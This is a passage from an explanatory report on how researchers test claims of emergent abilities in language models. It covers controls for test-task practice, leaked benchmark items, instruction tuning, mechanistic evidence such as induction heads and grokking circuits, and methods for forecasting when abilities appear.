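An advantage of this size can distort a scaling curve. Suppose that guessing scores 25%, that scores start to rise at 10²² training operations, and that each tenfold increase after that adds 20 points. An older model trained with 10²² operations scores 25%, and a newer one trained with 10²³ scores 52%. A researcher who ignored the models' dates would attribute all 27 points to scale, although 7 of them come from other changes between the two periods.

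To find out what had changed, the researchers fine-tuned every model (trained it further) on the same data and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The remaining difference in a separate analysis was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K. The GSM8K estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so it doesn't rule out a gap of about 6 points in either direction.

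Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned only some of the older models, which created a gap much like the one between old and new models. Fine-tuning all the older models removed it. In the second, they varied the question format of two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Newer models had no significant advantage when scored by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, but did much better when the prompt listed the options and asked them to pick one. On MMLU, their advantage disappeared when the prompt no longer listed the options. Newer models had therefore mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more.

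### What happens to the jump

The same preparation changes the scale at which an ability seems to emerge. Using only the older models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the MMLU test at several stages of fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, scores began to rise at about 10²² training operations, the scale of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of the Pythia model with 410 million. A straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of training compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. GSM8K showed a similar pattern.

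Performance on MMLU still improved sharply between 10²² and 10²³ operations when measured with the Brier score, as did performance on ARC and HellaSwag in the multiple-choice format. Removing the list of options gave a smoother curve, even when performance was measured by accuracy. The list was evidently a task demand that the smaller models couldn't meet.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that emergence moves to smaller models as models train on the test task, although they describe it as gradually disappearing. The fitted curve still has a point where performance starts to rise, at about one-seventeenth of the previous scale. Only the two smallest models in the study now fall below that point, which is partly why a straight line fits so well. The finding undermines any claim that an ability requires a particular scale, but not the claim that some models are too small to have it.

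The adjustment also doesn't work equally well on every benchmark. Newer models led on five harder benchmarks too. When the researchers tested the models they had already fine-tuned, the gap vanished on GPQA and on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. It shrank by 40% on BIG-Bench Hard, by 33% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark called MATH, and by 19% on MMLU Pro, whose questions have ten options instead of four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. This suggests that the practice questions did not match the test closely enough, but newer models may also have a real advantage on harder material.

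### Does the adjustment teach the ability?

A small model that passes after training on 600,000 mathematics problems may have learned mathematics from them, in which case the training created the ability instead of revealing it.

The objection is weak for MMLU. Most of the practice questions tested reading comprehension, so they could hardly have taught law or chemistry, and the gap between old and new models also disappeared without extra training when the researchers changed the format. The objection is much stronger for GSM8K, because the practice problems exercise the same skill the benchmark measures and there is no format change to serve as a second check. The GSM8K result shows how well models of each size can do mathematics after intensive practice, but it doesn't show that the smaller ones had the ability beforehand.

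Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reduce the amount of teaching. They first train the model on a single question with a known answer to teach it the format. The model then answers each test question many times, and the training program rewards whichever answer is most common. If the model answers 1,235 in 9 of 16 attempts, the program rewards those nine attempts, whether or not 1,235 is right. The model never sees another correct answer or anyone else's worked solution.

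They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models for mathematics, and to versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. Before the adjustment, the further-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 27 points higher on average than the original. The gap almost vanished afterwards, but models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept an advantage. The method can therefore remove differences in familiarity without making all models look equal.

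These results weaken the objection but don't refute it, because rewarding a model's most common answers could still improve its reasoning. The 27-point gap comes from scores published by different research teams, so differences in prompts and settings may explain some of it. Wang and Heckel warn that the second stage can fail if a model starts with too little competence, which limits its use on the smallest models in an emergence study.

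The choice of practice material also affects scores. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections in turn, its score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents learn from experience, points out that a gain may only reflect the reuse of a template if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, and that a lack of improvement is inconclusive if the tasks have nothing in common with the test.

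For the addition test, a team could train one copy of each model on history questions in the same answer format, and another copy on three-digit sums that are not in the test. Suppose models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 0, 3 and 80% without this training. If training on history questions raises these scores to 35, 60 and 82%, the format was hiding an ability to add. If the scores hardly change after training on history questions but reach 90, 96 and 99% after training on sums, the smaller models can learn to add, but the result doesn't show that they already could.

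### Instruction tuning and examples in the prompt

After the main training, developers usually do instruction tuning, which trains the model on tasks phrased as instructions and paired with good answers. If they tune only the largest models, or if tuning helps large models more, the improvement can look like a new ability.

Sheng Lu and colleagues tested this explanation in a 2024 paper. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team used 22 tasks and four model families: GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon. Lu's team compared models with and without instruction tuning, and prompts with and without worked examples. According to *Are emergent abilities in large language models*, an online discussion of the preprint, the 18 models in that version ranged from 60 million to 175 billion parameters. Of 14 tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, only two still showed emergence when models had neither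 instruction tuning nor examples. One tested knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and the other tested grammar with nonsense words.

Lu and colleagues concluded that the other apparent abilities came from in-context learning, combined with memory and skill with language. They suggested that instruction tuning helps models use in-context learning even when the prompt contains no examples.

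The experiment shows that these jumps depended on examples or tuning, but not that the models lacked the underlying abilities. A model without instruction tuning may respond to a question given without examples by writing more questions, because they are a plausible continuation of the text. It may have failed only because it didn't recognise the task. Removing the examples takes away one possible source of the ability, but it also makes the task harder to recognise.

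Some of the same researchers looked more closely at instruction tuning in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025). They tuned 90 models with up to 13 billion parameters, then compared the tuned models, prompted without examples, to the original models, prompted with examples. Their results were significantly correlated across tasks. On six BIG-bench tasks, three of which earlier work had called emergent, the tuned models solved none that the originals could not. Both also did badly when the researchers translated the prompts into Scottish Gaelic.

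The BIG-bench result is better evidence than the correlation, which could arise simply because some tasks are harder than others for any model. It suggests that tuning mostly made existing abilities easier to use. But it comes from only six tasks and fairly small models, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some test items in training.

Whether this explains emergence away depends on whether in-context learning counts as emergent. In the online discussion, a commenter called it the main emergent ability of language models. One of the paper's authors replied that it isn't emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, because it seems to improve predictably with scale. Under the standard definition, though, in-context learning is itself emergent if only larger models can do it. Lu and colleagues' account is therefore simpler, because it replaces many separate jumps with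 a single, more general ability, but it leaves open whether that ability develops gradually or suddenly.

The broader conclusions went well beyond the evidence. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), which announced the study, said that language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" and would remain predictable and safe. Later models have proved the first prediction wrong. Berti and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on PhD-level science questions. Such models had extensive further training in reasoning, so their success does not refute Lu and colleagues' explanation of the earlier jumps. But experiments on the earlier models could not show what later training would achieve.

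One model can outscore another because more effort went into its prompts. Suppose a model's score varies across wordings of a prompt with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a team reports the best of 20 prompts for the largest model but tries only one on each smaller model, the largest gains an advantage of about 5.6 points on average. The team should give every model the same prompts and choose the best one using a separate set of questions. It should also test prompts with no examples, a few and many, because a jump that appears only with examples supports only a claim about learning from them.

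### Leaked test items

Leakage differs from practice in that the training data contain the test items themselves. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report finding exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in one set of training data for the open model Olmo 3. The model's developers have since corrected the error. The problem also affects the most capable models. OpenAI reports in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every leading model it tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact problem details for some tasks in that programming benchmark.

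When the training data are available, researchers can search them for test items. The usual methods look for shared strings of words or characters, so they miss reworded items. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text for "semantic duplicates", from which a model can learn enough to solve a test item even though the wording differs. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a collection from programming contests. No standard filter they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

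More thorough searches are practical for small collections. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about 5 million pairs, checking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similarities in meaning. A similar search of trillions of tokens would take far more computation.

Altering the test items takes less work, but a model may fail the altered items only because they are harder, as in the dispute over analogies. Success on altered items doesn't rule out leakage either. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, and its accuracy on the original items rose by about 20 points, both in that half and in the half it hadn't seen. When they mixed reworded items into ordinary training data at a rate they considered realistic, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the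 unseen half than models trained without the reworded items.

Test items written after training ended are the best protection against exact copies. They need a human comparison to confirm that they are as difficult as the old ones, and they don't stay new for long. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for its compromised programming benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, the best models' scores on it then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The scores alone can't show how much of that rise came from better programming, practice or leakage.

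Using new items also doesn't control for practice on the test task. The organisers of a public leaderboard chose GPQA and MuSR partly because they believed models had not seen the items. Newer models still outperformed older ones on both, but this advantage disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models the same practice.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance. If training raises the target score but not the control score, the model has probably learned something specific to the target. If both rise, the skill may be more general, or the two benchmarks may be similar. For instance, training on reworded MBPP problems also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, from 55% to 67%.

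### Choosing the controls

| Possible cause of the jump | Control | Result that points to this cause | If the training data are secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on the test task | Give every model the same practice | The jump shrinks or moves to smaller models | Works if the team can fine-tune the models |
| Familiarity with the format | Give practice on unrelated questions in that format, or change the format | Small models improve sharply | Changing the format still works |
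| Leaked items | Search the training data, and write new items of equal difficulty | The large model does much worse on new items, but people do not | Use new items, and check whether the model can recite old ones |
| Instruction tuning | Test tuned and untuned versions of every size | Only the tuned versions show the jump | Works if the developer releases both versions |
| In-context learning | Vary the number of examples from zero upwards | The jump appears only with examples | Works |
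| Unequal prompting | Use the same prompts and number of attempts for every model | The jump shrinks | Works |

Equal practice is especially useful when the training data are secret, because the team doesn't need to know what each model has already seen. But the team needs enough practice material to train the models until further training makes little difference. Otherwise, the models that started with more experience will stay ahead. Equal practice can also take a lot of computing time. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

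If the training data and the model's parameters are both secret, the team can usually control only the items and the prompts. A model that recites a test item has almost certainly seen it, but a model that can't recite it may still have trained on a reworded version. The team can therefore report that one model outperformed another on new items under the same prompts, but can't attribute the difference to scale.

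## Looking for a matching change inside the model

If a jump survives the earlier checks on the metric, seeds, training data and prompts, the team can say that larger models do better on the test, but not what changed inside them. Two networks may get the same score even if one has memorised the sums and the other calculates them. Evidence from inside the network can show whether a mechanism formed, when it formed and whether the ability depends on it. Krakauer and colleagues would not speak of emergence without such evidence.

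### From locating a part to changing how it forms

Most language models are transformers, whose layers each contain several attention heads. For every token, a head calculates how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies information from those tokens in proportion. Researchers often study heads because they can see which tokens each one attends to and switch it off separately.

The simplest way to find the relevant parts of a model is to train a probe, a small program that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal activity. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. A powerful probe may even learn to work out the property itself.

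Activation patching provides stronger evidence. Researchers save one component's activity as the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then insert it when the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component affects which city the model names. To study addition, a team could insert activity from 687 + 548, where the last digits produce a carry, into a run on 681 + 548, where they don't. If the answer changes from 1,229 to 1,239, the component probably passes on the carry.

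| Step | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Locate candidate parts | The parts contain or pass on relevant information | Whether the ability depends on them |
| Track them over checkpoints | They change at about the same time as the ability | Whether something else caused both changes |
| Disable them in the trained model | The trained model performs worse without them | Whether the ability needed them in order to develop |
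| Block, move or encourage their formation | Changing the mechanism's development changes the ability's | Whether the intervention had side effects |

Disabling a part of a network is weaker evidence than it seems, because a part that has lost its function may be so entangled with others that removing it can still do damage. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) compare such parts to the human tailbone, and for this reason they prefer to intervene while the model is learning.

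### Induction heads

The best-studied case begins with a simple pattern. Suppose a model reads A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token. C is a good prediction for the next token, because C followed B last time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, attribute this prediction to two attention heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position. The position of C then also records that B came before it.
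2. At the second B, a head in a later layer finds the position that records a preceding B, which is the position of C, and raises the probability of C.

The head in the later layer is the induction head. It applies the same rule to any tokens, so it isn't relying on memorised phrases. Olsson and colleagues identified such heads by giving models repeated sequences of random tokens and looking for heads that attended to the right position and raised the probability of the token there.

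"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also measures in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which is a broader measure than tests with worked examples. Of the 34 models analysed, those with at least two layers showed a difference of less than 0.15 early in training and about 0.4 later. Since the loss is −ln(p), a difference of 0.4 means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the 500th token as at the 50th (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49). Most of this improvement came between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which was 1 to 2% of the way through training for the large models. During the same period, induction heads formed and the overall loss curve had a visible bump.

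The models' errors changed in the way this mechanism would cause. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, one model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This timing could still be a coincidence, especially as most of the models trained on the same tokens in the same order. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing the current token with a "key" for each earlier position. In the altered models, each key was a mixture of two neighbouring ones:

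new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets s to a value between 0 and 1. The key for C can then contain information about B without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which normally develop no induction heads and very little in-context learning, acquired in-context learning with this change. Models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than usual. These results are much better evidence of a causal link than the shared timing.

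The researchers also switched off heads one at a time. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. For most other heads, switching one off increased the in-context learning score. This can happen because the score is the difference between two losses, and damage to ordinary prediction leaves more for the context to make up. A team that uses this kind of score should report both losses as well as the difference.

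Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence for large models. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found induction heads that also helped to translate between English, French and German, but this doesn't show that such heads account for most of what the model learns from context. They did not disable heads in their full-scale models, partly because the computation needed to test every head grows roughly as N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters. A model a thousand times larger would need about 10,000 times as much.

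*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites later evidence that some induction heads turn into heads of another type, which come to dominate learning from worked examples. So the mechanism that forms during a jump may not be the one that supports the ability in the finished model.

The transition was also abrupt over training, whereas across model sizes the only sharp change was between one layer and two. The improvement was about the same in all the larger models.

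### A circuit that grows before the score rises

In grokking, a network quickly learns its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones until its accuracy on them jumps much later in training. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens during this delay in a one-layer transformer.

The network learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training example correctly, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100%.

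Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns numbers into angles on a circle and adds the angles. Its preference for each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single term would leave close competitors. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. If all five terms have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and that wrong answer only about 1.4.

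The researchers used the five values of k, called key frequencies, to define two progress measures. These are numbers computed from a model's internals that track a mechanism while it forms. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the circuit for addition improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit instead of on memory.

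| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Continues to fall | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit was therefore growing for about 8,000 epochs before performance on new pairs improved. The sudden improvement came while the network was discarding its memorised answers. Replacing accuracy with a continuous metric would not have revealed the earlier growth, because the ordinary loss on new pairs, which is continuous, also dropped suddenly.

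The evidence for the circuit is unusually strong because the researchers compared the key frequencies with the others. Removing any key frequency increased the loss considerably, while removing any one of the others did not increase it. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%.

However, Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the finished network before they could track the circuit, and they could not have predicted when the jump would come. The effect also required weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, or some similar pressure. It disappeared with enough training data, because the losses on old and new pairs then fell sharply together. Language models rarely train on the same small set of examples thousands of times, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nobody has shown that numerical findings about grokking apply directly to large-scale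 training.

### Grammar and the order of events

Chen and colleagues studied a more realistic task with BERT, a 12-layer language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may link "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds".

In all three runs the researchers examined, these links appeared abruptly at about the same point in training. Soon afterwards, scores began to rise on a test of whether the model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair. Both changes happened during a steep fall in loss between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, and the jumps remained with continuous metrics.

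Chen and colleagues tested whether the links mattered by adding a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives averages over three runs of each kind after 100,000 steps.

| Attention to grammatical links | Loss | Score on the grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
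| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppression lowered the grammar score, but it also made the model worse at predicting words in general, so some of the decline may be a side effect. The models with extra encouragement are evidence against this, because their grammar score did not fall even though their loss was much worse. A penalty of equal strength on attention between unrelated words would be a more direct control.

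Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the links are necessary for grammatical ability is too strong. A score of 67% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, and they acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to do some of what the links do. Runs with stronger links also did not have better language abilities. The experiment supports the narrower claim that suppressing the links during training impairs the ability that normally follows them.

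### Breakthroughs hidden in the average

Induction heads cause a bump in the overall loss curve when they form, but most sudden gains in ability are too small to show up in the loss averaged over all tokens.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such leaps with a method called POLCA. At each step, training moves all of a model's parameters at once. POLCA divides this movement into separate directions, much as one can divide a walk downhill into a northward part and an eastward part. It then estimates how much of the change in loss on each token came from each direction. To a first approximation, this is

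(slope of the token's loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction)

with a correction for curvature. A clustering program then groups tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

The researchers trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups mostly matched the position of the digit in the answer. Digits that needed a carry made up at most 51% of any of these groups, but 97% of one group found with POLCA. About 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

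They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, and the groups often matched grammatical constructions. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

POLCA can suggest where to look, but it does not establish that carrying depends on the directions it picks out. Establishing that would require disabling those directions or preventing movement along them. The 97% figure also comes from the best of many groups. POLCA makes separate groups for every direction, so it has more chances to produce a nearly pure one. A team that finds a promising group should check it on new sums and in a second training run.

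### How gradual changes produce a sudden one

Hidden leaps can add up to a smooth curve. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) showed that gradual changes can also produce a leap in two-layer transformers. Each model saw two handwritten characters with labels, then had to label a third character that matched one of them. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while, because the models had learned only to choose between the two labels shown. It then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

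Singh and colleagues fixed some of the model's computations in their finished form from the start of training and let it learn the rest. They took the method from optogenetics, a technique for precisely controlling nerve cells in living brains. The loss fell smoothly when the model had to learn only how to copy the label, and fairly smoothly when it had to learn only how to match the characters. The sudden drop returned when the model had to learn both the matching and the earlier step that records the previous token.

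A simplified version of their mathematical model explains why. Suppose the output is a × b × c, the target is 1, and training minimises ½(1 − abc)². The speed at which a changes is then

bc(1 − abc)

If b and c are small, a hardly changes, however wrong the output is. Suppose all three start at 0.1 and grow together. The output takes about 8 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, but only another 1.4 to reach 0.73. If b and c are fixed at 1, a changes at a speed of 1 − a, so progress is fastest at the start and there is no delay.

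Singh and colleagues tested this account by changing the data. Adding more characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, and adding more labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the jump in the complete model.

In these experiments, the loss still dropped suddenly when the researchers left only one working head in the second layer, so the sudden drop doesn't require many heads. It seems to come from steps that are of little use without one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes the drop to the combined contributions of many heads, but that is a different finding from the same paper.

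Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other head had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head alone could reach about 98% accuracy. A team that disabled only one head at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered much. Teams should also disable groups of heads and test each head with the others switched off.

A model's behaviour can jump even when its internal mechanisms change smoothly, so a jump in behaviour doesn't prove that anything inside the model changed suddenly. For example, a team might find that a circuit for addition grows steadily with model size while accuracy rises sharply. Both results can be correct, and the team should report them as separate findings.

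### What brain damage and a microprocessor can teach

Neuroscientists have long had to decide what they can conclude from brain damage. Before the main experiment, they often run a localiser, a short task that identifies a brain region in each person. To find the language areas, for instance, they compare the brain's responses to sentences and to strings of made-up words.

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this method to 18 language models in a 2024 paper. They disabled the units that responded more strongly to sentences than to made-up words. This severely impaired performance on language tasks, while disabling randomly chosen units did not. They also looked for units that specialise in reasoning and in social understanding, but found them only in some models.

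A comparison with random units shows that the location of the damage matters. To show that two abilities depend on different parts, neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs only one task and damage to another region impairs only the other task. The scores in this table are hypothetical.

| Parts disabled | Addition | History quiz |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% |
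| Candidate parts for addition | 20% | 68% |
| Candidate parts for history | 78% | 30% |
| Random parts of equal size (average of 99 sets) | 77% | 67% |

If the team had disabled only the candidate parts for addition, addition might have failed because it was more fragile than history. Other damage impaired history but spared addition, which makes this explanation unlikely. Anthropic found that removing J-space patterns impaired flexible reasoning but left most basic abilities intact. That finding is open to the same doubt, because flexible reasoning may be easier to disrupt.

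Even a clean dissociation can mislead. In a 2017 paper, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the microprocessor in an early Atari games console, a chip that engineers already understood completely. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, would still start. Some transistors were essential for just one game. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have concluded that certain transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, but the transistors carry out basic operations that are not specific to any game.

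Even if addition fails when certain attention heads are disabled, those heads may not do the adding. They might read digits or keep track of positions, and answering the quiz might not require either. The team should therefore include tasks that share parts of the work, such as copying a number or comparing two numbers. It should also predict which errors the damage will cause. If the heads handle carrying, disabling them should change a correct answer of 1,235 to something like 1,225 or 1,135, and leave sums without carrying mostly correct.

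Each random set used for comparison should contain as many parts as the candidate set, with similar levels of activity and from the same layers, because damage to an early layer can disrupt everything after it. If none of 99 random sets lowers accuracy as much as the candidate set does, an arbitrary set would have had a 1 in 100 chance of producing that result. This calculation is valid only if the team chose the candidate parts using different sums from those in the test. The test is also worth repeating with a gentler form of damage, such as replacing a part's activity with its average instead of zero, since the rest of the network may never have encountered a zero there during training.

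### What researchers could not yet show in late 2026

The most convincing experiments used very small models. Nanda and colleagues' main network had one layer, Singh and colleagues' models had two, and Kangaslahti and colleagues' had three. Developers would want to detect new abilities in models that have hundreds of layers and learn many skills at once. Even in the one-layer network, working out the algorithm for addition modulo 113 took a great deal of manual effort.

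Nearly all of this evidence is also retrospective. Researchers usually find the mechanism in a finished model and then trace it back through the checkpoints, which is much easier than recognising it beforehand. They don't yet know whether internal signals can give useful warning before an ability appears.

Tracing a mechanism back through earlier checkpoints is also unreliable. A model may represent the same information differently at different checkpoints, so a probe trained on the final checkpoint may fail on an earlier one even if the information was there. The heads that carry out an algorithm can also change while the algorithm stays the same. Before reporting that a mechanism was absent, a team should train a new probe at each checkpoint and search all the heads again.

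Most of these experiments also follow models over training, while most claims of emergence compare models of different sizes. To test a claim about size, the team has to repeat the search in every model in the family. If it finds the circuit for carrying only in the models that can add, and disabling the circuit removes the ability in each of them, the internal evidence supports the claim. If smaller models that fail the test also have the circuit, something else is causing the failure, perhaps the answer format or another step that hasn't developed yet. If the team finds no circuit in any of the models, it has learned little, because current methods could easily miss one in a large network.

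## Testing whether the ability could have been forecast

A jump in ability can be real, and come with a matching change inside the model, yet still have been predictable. Wei and colleagues wrote that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. A team can test this by hiding the larger models' results, forecasting them from the smaller models' results, and comparing the forecasts with the actual results.

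### Running the test

In the hypothetical family that met the rule for a jump, seven models with 0.1 to 100 billion parameters scored 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 20 and 80% on addition. The team sets the cut-off at 10 billion parameters and gives a forecaster only the first five scores. The forecaster shouldn't know the other two, because someone who has seen the 80% may favour a formula that bends upwards.

The forecast also needs a simple baseline to beat. One possible baseline predicts no change from the last visible score. Another converts the last two visible scores to log odds and extends the straight line through them.

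| | Score at 30 billion | Score at 100 billion | Size at which accuracy reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3% | 3% | Never |
| Straight line in log odds | 8% | 21% | About 420 billion |
| Actual result | 20% | 80% | About 55 billion |

The straight-line forecast is 59 points too low for the largest model, and it puts the 50% mark at nearly eight times the model size where it actually occurs. The team should score both errors, because a method can predict when an ability starts to appear and still be badly wrong about the level it reaches.

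The forecaster also states an interval, such as a range with a 90% chance of containing the score. The usual formulas for such intervals assume that the fitted curve has the right shape, which is in doubt beyond the data. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, shows by simulation that standard intervals for loss contain the true value too rarely at larger amounts of computation. The team should also report the interval's width, because a range from 0 to 100% would always contain the score. The team needs forecasts of many abilities to check whether 90% intervals are right nine times out of ten.

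A failed forecast doesn't prove that an ability was unpredictable, because the developer may have trained the small models badly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They could not fit a reliable curve when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. With 64 combinations they could fit one, but it was accurate only with 256. They also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, so forecasts fail too often for a failure to show that an ability is emergent.

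### Getting a signal from models that score zero

If every small model scores at chance, the data fit both a flat line and a curve that is about to rise. PassUntil looks for a trend by sampling thousands of answers. Two newer methods make the task easier by a known amount, test the small models on the easier versions, and extrapolate the results to the original task.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, do this by fine-tuning. They assume that accuracy stays at a floor until the training loss falls to some threshold, then rises in a straight line. Fine-tuning on the task moves the threshold to weaker models, as practice did in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, and more examples move it further. Their "emergence law" makes the threshold depend on a power of the logarithm of the number of examples:

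threshold = C + k (ln D)^α

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the researchers fit C, k and α to the results of small models. To forecast the threshold for models that have not been fine-tuned, they set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt.

Suppose C is 1.7, k is 0.05 and α is 1. Models fine-tuned on 4,000 examples start to improve at a loss of 2.11, and models fine-tuned on 250 examples at 1.98. The law predicts that models given a prompt with five examples start to improve at 1.78. The extrapolation therefore covers a bigger change in loss (0.20) than the data (0.14), so results from the smallest fine-tuning sets matter most.

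Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the prediction met their criterion for success, which was to be within 0.1 of the true threshold. They then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful forecast.

| Task | What it tests | Computation at the jump, relative to the best model used in the forecast |
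|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed between two that succeeded, and the figure of 3.9 is based on the earlier success. Snell and colleagues also compared several versions of their formula on these same four tasks, so the errors may be larger on a new task.

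An error of 0.1 in loss can also mean a large error in predicted model size. In a separate experiment, Snell and colleagues used LLaMA 2 models to forecast when the ability to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, would appear. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. The forecast put the threshold at a loss about 0.15 lower than that model's, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with an interval from 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in loss would change the predicted size by a factor of roughly two or three. They could not check the forecast because there was no larger LLaMA 2 model. Their method also predicts only where improvement begins, not how high the score will go.

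In place of fine-tuning, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give the model hints. They reveal part of a worked solution, or combine the model's next-token scores with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. Leaving aside an adjustable floor and ceiling, their formula is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

C is the logarithm (base 10) of training computation and H is the amount of help. If β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 3, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as a tenfold increase in computation. A model that scores 0.25% without help would then score 4.7% with H = 1, the same as a model trained with 100 times as much computation and given no help. If this equivalence holds at every scale, small models' scores with help predict larger models' scores without it.

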